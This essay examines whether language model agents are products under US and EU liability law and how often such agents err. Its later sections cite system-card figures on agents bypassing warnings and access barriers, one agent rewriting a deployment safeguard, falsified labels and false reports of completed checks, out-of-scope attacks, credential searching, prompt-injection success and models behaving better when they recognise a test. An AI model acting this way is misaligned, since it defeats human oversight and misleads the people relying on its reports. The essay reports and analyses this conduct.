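# What level of safety can people reasonably expect from a probabilistic language model agent?

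## What makes a product legally defective, and do AI agents count as products?

Product liability law decides when the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm the product does. The maker usually owes nothing when a kitchen knife cuts someone or a ladder tips over. The maker pays when the product had a defect, meaning it was less safe than the law requires, and the defect caused the harm. Courts developed these rules for cars, bottles and drugs, and now have to decide how they apply to language model agents. These are systems in which a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, plans and takes actions with tools, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments, with limited supervision. An agent will sometimes act wrongly no matter how carefully its maker builds it, so the law has to set a limit on how much error is acceptable.

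Suppose a woman asks an agent to tidy a folder on her home computer. The agent mistakes scanned family records for duplicates and permanently deletes them, including her late father's photographs. The agent tidies folders correctly thousands of times a day for other people, and nobody at the company behind it was careless. Can she make the company pay for the loss?

In an ordinary negligence claim, an injured person has to prove that the maker was careless. Under strict liability, the maker is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it took care. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces strict liability to changes in technology. In the nineteenth century, only someone who had a contract with the seller could usually sue over a dangerous product. That changed with the car, when a New York court in *MacPherson v. Buick* let an injured driver sue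 the manufacturer directly, though still for carelessness. Mass production then strengthened the case for strict liability, because buyers could not see how goods were made, while manufacturers could test their goods, insure themselves and spread the cost of accidents over the price. In 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, set out strict liability for defective products.

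The woman still has to show a defect, and US law recognizes three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, like a hairline crack that makes one Coca-Cola bottle explode. A design defect exists when the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious.

Her claim fits better as one about design, since the agent could delete files permanently without asking, or about warning, than as one about a manufacturing defect. Like the exploding bottle, the deletion was one bad result among thousands of good ones. But the bottle had a crack that the others lacked, while the agent that deleted her records ran the same software as the agent that tidied someone else's folder a minute later, so no copy departed from the intended design.

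There are two competing tests for whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test instead weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a reasonable alternative design, which is a feasible change that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. In the folder example, the alternative might be an agent that moves files to a recycle bin. Most US courts now use some form of risk-utility for design claims, according to Sharkey, though few have adopted the strictest version, which requires the plaintiff to produce the alternative design. In the EU and the UK, the standard is the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

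### Product or service?

All of this presupposes that the agent is a product. If it is a service, the woman is generally back to proving carelessness.

As Sharkey explains, courts distinguished products from services because they did not want to hold physicians, accountants or architects strictly liable for advice that turned out badly. One California court described a product as a physical article whose defect people can ultimately measure objectively, and a service as human performance, which a court judges by what was reasonable in the circumstances. An agent fits neither description well. Its maker builds it once and copies it, like a product, and no human performs the task. Yet it has no physical form, and it handles each job afresh, much as a hired assistant would.

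Sharkey would abandon the old line altogether. On this view, a claim should proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and the scale of harm AI can do is reason enough to call it a product. Courts have so far been more cautious. In the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), seven law professors note that the 1998 US Restatement defines a product as tangible, but applies its rules to other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible products. They add that US courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

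Courts have taken different approaches to whether social media platforms are products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California state court dismissed a design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook, as a platform that connects people, more like a service. A federal court in the same state considered whether each disputed feature was a product and declined to label whole platforms.

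### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* extended the feature-by-feature approach to language models. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had started using the Character.AI companion chatbot shortly after turning fourteen. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that the chatbot's output was speech users had a constitutional right to receive.

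In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Conway reasoned that the conversations might have done the harm, but that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects in the app. The app was therefore a product for Garcia's claims, but only where those claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' speech rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

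The ruling carries limited weight because it came on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, as The Dispatch explains, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could win. No judge or jury decided whether the app was defective, which test of defectiveness applied, or whether the app caused the death. Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an immediate appeal, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning and no other court has to follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raised the possibility that such intermediate wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

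Still, a claim about an agent seems more likely to fall on the product side of Conway's dividing line than a claim about a chatbot. A companion chatbot does its harm through words, so a court has to separate the design of the app from what the characters express. Deleting a folder expresses nothing, so a court that took the *Garcia* approach to the lost family records would have little trouble tracing the claim to the software rather than to any idea in it.

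### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of pending cases is in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted a petition on 3 February 2026 to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI before one judge (JCCP 5431). They include *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a boy who died by suicide. The petition describes ChatGPT as an unreasonably dangerous product and points to design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, and a tendency to flatter and agree.

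OpenAI supported coordination but does not accept the "product" label. According to National Law Review, its filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". The proceeding's official title does not resolve this dispute, and neither does Murphy's order, which paused challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from 14 October. The advocacy organisation behind them expects them to join the coordinated cases.

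OpenAI has made the argument more bluntly in Florida, in suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about times, places, guns and ammunition. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued in May 2026. Two more plaintiffs followed in July, and Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reported another suit in August, by Reese Gourley, a survivor.

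OpenAI widened its defence over the autumn. In September it told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits. Its arguments included that a chatbot bears no liability when a criminal misuses facts it supplied, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

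Joshi's complaint, by contrast, treats ChatGPT as a product that OpenAI markets, licenses and sells by subscription. The plaintiffs' best-publicised reply, though, concerns speech. In October a widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the product argument, in Florida or in the California proceeding.

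The effect of such a ruling on agents would depend on its grounds. A court could dismiss the Florida suits because a criminal stood between the chatbot and the victims, or because the chatbot only passed on facts. Neither reason would help the maker of an agent that deleted a folder on its own. A holding that ChatGPT is not a product would affect agents much more, since OpenAI began rolling out a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT in October 2026.

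### The European routes

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, expressly lists software as a product. Its explanatory text gives AI systems as an example, wherever they run, including on the provider's own servers. The directive does not cover services as such, and it is still disputed whether a provider gives people a software tool or uses software to do something for them. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet settled this, but the European Law Institute, an independent law-reform body, suggests three ways a chatbot or something similar could fall under the directive.

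The most direct is that the offering is itself software on the market. The institute compares a dealer who sells a defective car with a taxi company that drives passengers in one, and proposes four questions for telling the two apart:

- Who chose this software rather than some other means?
- Who decides when and how often it runs?
- Who enters the instructions or data?
- Who is first in line to check the result?

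A companion chatbot counts as a product. The folder-tidying agent seems to count as one too, because the woman chose it, started it and told it what to do. Whether she also checks its work is less clear, since people use agents to avoid watching each step, but she is still the first person able to notice that the photographs are missing. The institute's own example of a self-driving car supports this conclusion. When a private buyer uses the car and it crashes, the car is a product in a claim against the manufacturer, even though the buyer was not driving.

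Product liability may also cover software that a business uses in the background to provide a service. In *Veedfald* (2001), one hospital made a defective fluid and another hospital under the same authority used it to treat a patient. The court held that product liability could apply although the fluid had never been on sale. By analogy, a bookkeeping firm that builds its own agent to sort clients' papers may be liable as the agent's manufacturer, even though it sells a service. A firm that only bought the agent would not be liable as its manufacturer, just as a hospital in a 2011 case avoided product liability for another company's defective heated mattress. The institute doubts whether *Veedfald* applies to software that is closely integrated with the service.

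The remaining route starts from the app people use to reach a service, which is plainly software. If the app needs the online service to perform one of its functions, the service may count as a component of the app, and a dangerous service would then make the app defective. The institute itself asks whether this is too far-fetched.

Information is not a product, and this exclusion directly affects language models. In the *Krone* case (2021), the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute gives the example of a recipe for a horseradish poultice that tells people to leave it on the skin for eight hours instead of eight minutes. In the institute's tentative reading, the exclusion applies if an AI system only displays someone else's post with that error, but if the system composes the recipe itself, the injury comes from the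 way the product works and its maker can be liable. The Court of Justice may disagree. This reading goes further than *Garcia*, which excluded claims about ideas and expressions.

### The New Jersey bill

Some American legislators are trying to settle the product question by statute. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes Assembly Bill A5607, which would classify chatbots as consumer products. The bill covers general-purpose, customer service, productivity and companion chatbots, and applies to both developers and businesses that make chatbots available. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care and had never dealt with the user directly. Sponsors introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and a committee advanced it 5–1–1 on 19 October. In mid-November it was waiting in the Assembly Appropriations Committee and still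 had to go to the full Assembly, the Senate and the governor.

The text follows the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with two other advocacy groups. A similar bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), would treat chatbots as products under strict liability, but it stalled in March when the Illinois House sent it back to its Rules Committee.

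These bills may do more than classify chatbots as products. The New Jersey text would give providers a duty to ensure that the use of their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". Read literally, this duty would apply even without the defect that ordinary strict liability requires, so the law would tolerate no error that injures a user. Courts might well still require a defect, since the bills are meant to bring chatbots under existing product liability law.

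NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objects to treating AI systems as products. It argued against the Illinois bill that strict liability works for a brake pad or a pharmaceutical because such a product stays the same after it leaves the factory and does harm in a foreseeable way. AI systems, it said, change with updates, their effects depend on what users type, and nobody can predict every failure before release. The last point is true, and it is why residual error, the error that remains after every reasonable precaution, is a hard problem for the law. But drugs, which have been subject to product liability for decades, also have risks that nobody predicts before release. Sharkey points out that new risks almost always emerge once a large and varied population takes a drug. NetChoice's objection is a better argument against liability without a defect than against calling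 the software a product.

### Which losses count

Even if the agent is a defective product, the woman's claim can still fail, because product liability covers only certain kinds of loss. In the US these are typically physical injury and property damage. Courts usually leave purely financial loss to contract law. The law is less settled on whether deleted files count as damaged property.

According to the European Law Institute, only natural persons can claim under the EU directive, so a company whose agent wipes its customer database cannot. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers damage to property unless the owner uses that property exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if the owner does not use the data for work at all. Damage to a laptop used both at home and for work is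 therefore covered, but the loss of a digital address book used for both is not. Disclosure, copying and unauthorised access do not count as damage to data.

For some errors that an agent might make, and assuming a defect that caused the loss, the rules work out like this:

| What the agent does | Kind of loss | Does the EU directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes private family photographs | Destruction of private data | Yes |
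| Corrupts an address book for both family and clients | Damage to mixed-use data | No |
| Emails private records to a stranger | Disclosure of data | No |
| Turns off the heating, so that pipes burst at home | Damage to property | Yes |
| Pays the wrong person | Purely financial loss | No |

So the woman with the lost records has a claim in Europe that she might not have in the US. She could recover financial losses caused by the deletion, such as a data recovery specialist's bill. Compensation for the photographs' sentimental value depends on whether her country's law covers that kind of loss in other cases. If she could restore everything from a backup at no cost, she may have suffered no loss.

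The exclusion of financial loss leaves out a large part of what can go wrong with agents. People use them for shopping, bookings, invoices and tax forms, and when an agent buys the wrong ticket or misses a filing deadline, nobody is injured and no property is damaged. Anyone who wants that money back has to rely on contract, negligence or consumer protection law. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied mainly on allegedly false claims of safety, and Bernard and Hendrix report that their complaints include poor tax advice and "rogue" agents. A bill in New York, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), would cover some financial losses by making companies liable when a chatbot's misleading or incorrect information causes them. But the bill is about information, and an agent can lose a user's money without telling the user anything false.

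## Why do language model agents make errors, and how often?

The agent that deleted the woman's photographs might have tidied the same folder correctly on another run because of how a language model produces its output.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far. The software around it picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. In an agent, some of the text is commands. When the model writes a command to move files, for example, the software moves them and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

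Suppose the agent has reached a batch of old scans. The model gives "move" a probability of 98% and "delete" 1.5%, with the rest spread over other tokens. Most runs move the scans, but about one in 67 deletes them, even though the request and the files are the same. The runs can then diverge further, because the record of the deletion is now part of the text the model uses to choose what to do with the next batch.

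Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Runs still differ, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can affect which one the software picks.

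Removing the randomness would not remove the errors. If "delete" were the most probable token, an agent at temperature zero would delete the scans nearly every time. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified model of a legal drafting tool that makes no random choices. The model produced six correct pieces of legal argument in a row and then switched to inventing a court case. The researchers set its numbers by hand, so the result doesn't show how often real systems do this.

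### Why models produce falsehoods

Sampling explains why runs differ, but not why a wrong answer has any appreciable probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation for one kind of error, plausible falsehoods. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that all of this text is true, and prove that the model will generally produce falsehoods even so. They do it by comparing the task of generating statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a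 certain cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Then:

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes this gap small.

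The proof starts from the two ways a model can sort a statement wrongly. It can generate a falsehood with a probability above the cut-off, which adds directly to its error rate, or it can reject a true statement by giving it too little probability. But the total probability the model puts below the cut-off has to match that of the training text to within δ. True statements can take up only a little of this probability, because there are few of them and each one below the cut-off has a tiny share. The rest falls on falsehoods. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up only half of the sorting test.

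Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that never appeared in its training, and each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. The model does little better than chance at sorting right dates from wrong ones. Its error rate there is near one half, so the formula puts its error rate in generating birthdays near 100%. Kalai and colleagues also recover an earlier result that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with no training beyond pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

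Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. The second part of the argument is that many survive because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising expressions of doubt, since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others. In May 2025, they asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

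The bound applies to a model that closely imitates its training text, so it does not show that a maker cannot help its model's errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites true text from memory. Both would be useless, but a finished product can answer when it is confident and decline to answer otherwise.

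The definition of "error" also varies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework behind the birthday result, a fact is anything the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues' newer version divides plausible outputs into valid and erroneous ones. This is closer to ordinary usage and could in principle cover a wrong command as well as a false sentence.

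But an agent deciding whether two scans are duplicates has options that a model guessing a stranger's birthday lacks. It can open both files and compare them, and if it is still unsure, it can leave them alone or ask. So an error that nobody has yet removed is not necessarily unavoidable. The theorem shows that models trained in a certain way will make some errors. To show that the deletion of the photographs was unavoidable, the maker would also have to explain why the agent could not have compared the files, asked or used the recycle bin. The maker might answer that an agent that asks about every file saves nobody any work, but that argument is about how much work the precautions would add, and the mathematics of hallucination does not support it.

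### Long tasks and large numbers

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, a task of *n* steps has probability *rⁿ* of finishing without error. At 99.9% per step, a 200-step task has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of finishing without error. If a single error is enough to ruin the task, it fails about 18% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Failure over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 200 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
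|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Real errors are not independent. An agent that misreads a folder's structure at step 3 may act on that mistake at every later step. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so an agent may nearly always fail at one kind of task and rarely at another. And agents recover from some errors, though they cannot undo a permanent deletion. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail, most models coped well, which suggests that many failed steps do not cause the whole task to fail.

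Dependence between errors does not necessarily increase the share of tasks that contain one. At an average of one error per thousand steps, a 200-step task contains 0.2 errors on average, so at most 20% of tasks can contain an error, however the errors are related. If errors cluster, the share is lower because several fall in the same task. The 18% in the table is therefore close to the worst case, provided that the average is one in a thousand. But a rate measured on short tasks may not hold at step 150, when the agent is working from a long record that includes its own earlier mistakes.

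Large numbers of users have a similar effect. If an agent does something harmful once in a million uses, a billion uses will produce about a thousand harmful events. A person who gives the agent ten tasks a day has a less than 0.4% chance of such an event in a year, but the maker can be practically certain that it will happen to somebody. A faulty update may also affect many people at once, because it reaches all of them in the same week.

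Rates this low are also hard to establish in advance. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about three million error-free trials before it could say, with that confidence, that errors occur less than once in a million uses.

### What developers have measured

Developers now publish error rates for agents, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the workplace tests, both models had their default instructions to ask for the user's approval before certain purchases and messages.

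| What the testers counted | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | Office tasks designed to invite mistakes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | Same tests | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | Same tests | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | Same tests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | Run starts just after the agent meets the barrier | 64% | 19% |
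| Serious misbehaviour | Last turn of 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| False data labels | Simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Obeying malicious instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 1,810 selected attacks | 27.0% | 8.5% |

These percentages have different denominators, so readers can't add or rank them. Even within the office tests, GPT-6 Astra's 4.3% rate for unauthorised transactions is higher than its overall rate of 3.0%, which is possible only if OpenAI calculated the 4.3% over a smaller set of tests. The office tests used ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so ordinary users should see fewer errors. The 19% rate for working around barriers mostly involves low-stakes cases, and OpenAI ran that test without the outside safeguards that might have stopped the agent.

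The replayed coding tasks are closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took real tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had each model produce that turn again with simulated tools. A monitoring model then graded the results, flagging as serious any behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. This standard closely resembles the consumer expectations test, although a language model applied it. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags, about one for every 1,600 turns. In one case, a user wanted urgent changes deployed from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the deployment, and the agent rewrote the safeguard to make an exception.

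A flag doesn't necessarily mean that harm occurred, and OpenAI's engineers give their agents more access than most people would. But at the same rate, a billion turns would produce about 630,000 flags. Neither model was flagged at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a wider misaligned plan. By the rule of thumb above, zero such flags in 54,218 tasks is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 18,000.

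The rate at which agents falsely report completed work is harder to estimate. OpenAI picked coding tasks likely to tempt a model into misreporting, for example by claiming to have run a check that it had not run, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often. These ratios help compare models, but they don't show how often an agent's report is false, since a fourfold difference could mean 4% against 1% or 40% against 10%. In the data-label test, by the evaluation firm Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but this was a single artificial task. In the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra also drew milder flags, for things like overstating success, in 13.6% of cases.

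The measured success rate of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material depends heavily on how attacks are counted. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of the same model by the security firm Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios. The two tests used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but repeated attempts alone would explain part of the gap. Neither test measures the chance that a given web page will mislead the agent, because most pages contain no attack.

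The tests may also make agents look safer than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the comparison between the models more than it supports the absolute rates. Apollo Research saw signs of recognition in about half its samples at GPT-6 Astra's highest reasoning setting, and considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

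OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The September figures are therefore still a fair guide to current agents, though they may overstate how honestly those agents report on their work.

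### Repeated runs, and failure without harm

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent performs the same task. One agent with a 90% success rate might have a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, so it would complete a given task five times out of five only 59% of the time. Another might always succeed on nine kinds of task and always fail on a tenth. The second agent is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

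Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and the other with 26 airline customer service tasks. They set the temperature to zero wherever possible. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while four successes out of five score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04.

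Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones were not reliably better. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of approaching a task. Many models also did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, although the latest ones handled this modestly better. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the study's two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what people do with agents. Even so, seeing an agent do a job correctly is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent will do it correctly the next time.

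Failing at a task is different from causing harm. An agent that gives up or refuses has failed, but usually only wastes some time. An agent that deletes photographs while tidying a folder might pass a test that only checks whether the folder is tidy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore proposes counting a task as reliable only if every repeated run succeeds, leaves the data in the right state and has no side effects. It also notes that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic.

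Rabanser and colleagues measure harm by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, counting a minor one as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.025, as one that commits a serious violation in 2.5% of them, though most people would much prefer the first. Partly for this reason, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where a good average could hide a rare disaster. In their customer service tests, serious violations were rare, and the most common problem was a wrong charge or refund, a kind of financial loss that product liability usually doesn't cover.

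### Errors that makers could remove

The published figures also give some idea of how much error is residual. Every one of OpenAI's office tasks could be completed safely, so none of the bad outcomes was strictly unavoidable. It is harder to tell whether a maker could have trained or instructed the agent to find the safe way, but in many cases it evidently could have. Adding the instructions about asking for approval, with no change to the model, reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of the relevant tests.

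The UK government's AI Security Institute found an even larger effect in simulated cybersecurity exercises. GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In the data-label test, GPT-6 Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs once the instructions explained the harm they would do.

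With the approval instructions in place, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to a better model, GPT-6 Astra, reduced overall unintended outcomes from 8.0% to 3.0%. This is weaker evidence against the maker of the older model, because although these errors could be removed by September 2026, people may not have known how to remove them when GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

A precaution that reduces one kind of error may not reduce others. Adding the approval instructions to GPT-6 Astra cut unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%. Increases that small may be due to chance. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged less often than its predecessor overall, but more often for searching for passwords and other credentials, so a maker that removes one kind of error may still see another become more common.

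## What does the US consumer expectations test ask of an AI agent?

The consumer expectations test starts from what ordinary people assume about a product's safety, rather than from the error rate that developers can measure. People have had decades to form assumptions about cars and kettles, but agents are new, and many users may have only a vague belief that the software will mostly do what they tell it.

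### From section 402A to *Barker*

The test comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers defective products that are "unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Comment i, one of the drafters' notes to the section, defines this as danger "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer who purchases it", given what the community generally knows about such products. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the test was originally meant to protect sellers of products like sugar, butter and liquor, whose health risks everybody knows. A danger that people already know about therefore generally doesn't count against the seller, which could matter a great deal for language model agents because they are widely known to make mistakes.

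The Supreme Court of California expanded the test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader that toppled on sloping ground and injured its operator. *Barker* gave injured people two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product fell short of consumer expectations in foreseeable use. Even if it met those expectations, they can show that its design carries "excessive preventable danger". The second way is California's "risk-benefit" version of the risk-utility test, and the court added it because consumers often have no idea how safe a product could be.

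Under the rule restated in the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a plaintiff who relies on consumer expectations has to prove that the product fell short of them. Under the risk-benefit part, the plaintiff only has to prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof would help someone suing over an agent, because the maker holds most of the test results and knows which safeguards it considered and rejected.

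Under the consumer expectations part of the test, the *Barker* court observed, plaintiffs can often rely on circumstantial evidence, even when nobody can identify the specific fault. This would help a person whose agent wiped a disk, because they can't say what inside the model made that command probable, and the maker may not know either. The court was also wary of the argument that a product must have met expectations because it was identical to every other unit in its line. If courts accepted that argument, the maker of an agent could defend almost any design by pointing out that all its customers run the same software.

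### The limit of everyday experience

*Soule* narrowed the first part considerably. Terri Soule's Camaro collided with another car, the Camaro's front wheel broke loose, and its floor crumpled upward into the passenger compartment. Soule's ankles broke, and she blamed the wheel bracket and the frame. The trial judge told jurors they could decide the case on consumer expectations, and they awarded $1.65 million. The Supreme Court of California held that the instruction was wrong but let the award stand because the mistake had probably made no difference.

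The test applies only where users' everyday experience lets jurors conclude that a design fell below the "legitimate, commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions of its ordinary consumers". Jurors could conclude this about a car that explodes at a stoplight or one whose brakes fail as it leaves the dealership. But in the court's view, an ordinary driver doesn't know how a car's frame should behave in an angled collision at a disputed speed.

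This limit also determines how each side can use experts. Where common experience settles what is safe enough, neither side may call experts to tell jurors what consumers expect, and the maker may not defend itself with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise. Otherwise, jurors must weigh risks and benefits. Much of a lawsuit over an agent could therefore depend on whether the judge first finds that ordinary people have any usable expectation about the failure.

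General Motors wanted the court to exclude complex products from the consumer expectations test, and the court refused. An appeal court had earlier considered a dockboard, a spring-loaded ramp between a loading dock and a truck, that flew apart and injured a worker. It reasoned that a juror who had never seen one might still think, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." An agent is far more complicated than a dockboard, but people can recognise some of its failures just as easily without knowing how it works.

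*Harcourt* shows how strictly courts now apply the limit. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in a four-day-old Tesla Model X with its doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and ran the car into her. Harcourt relied on consumer expectations alone, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to start and drive a car. The California Court of Appeal accepted that this might be true but still ruled against her. Most injuries surprise the person injured, so if surprise were enough, most products that hurt someone would have a design defect.

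Two other parts of the ruling could hurt people suing over agents. Harcourt never clearly identified the safety feature the car lacked, so a plaintiff should probably allege that an agent deletes files without asking, not just that it lost them. The court also doubted that assumptions about ordinary cars applied to a Model X, which has no start button and has safety features that most cars lack. An agent's maker could make a similar argument about assumptions people have formed from ordinary software.

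### How many states keep the test

The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, dropped consumer expectations as a separate test for design defects and kept them as one factor in weighing risks and benefits. It also required the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. Not all courts followed it, and scholars disagree about how many states still use the older test.

*The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2020) counts fifteen states that use only the consumer expectations test, eighteen that use only the risk-utility test, nine that recognise both, and eight that have their own rules. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune) found only seven states in 2024 that keep the classic consumer expectations test: Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Vermont.

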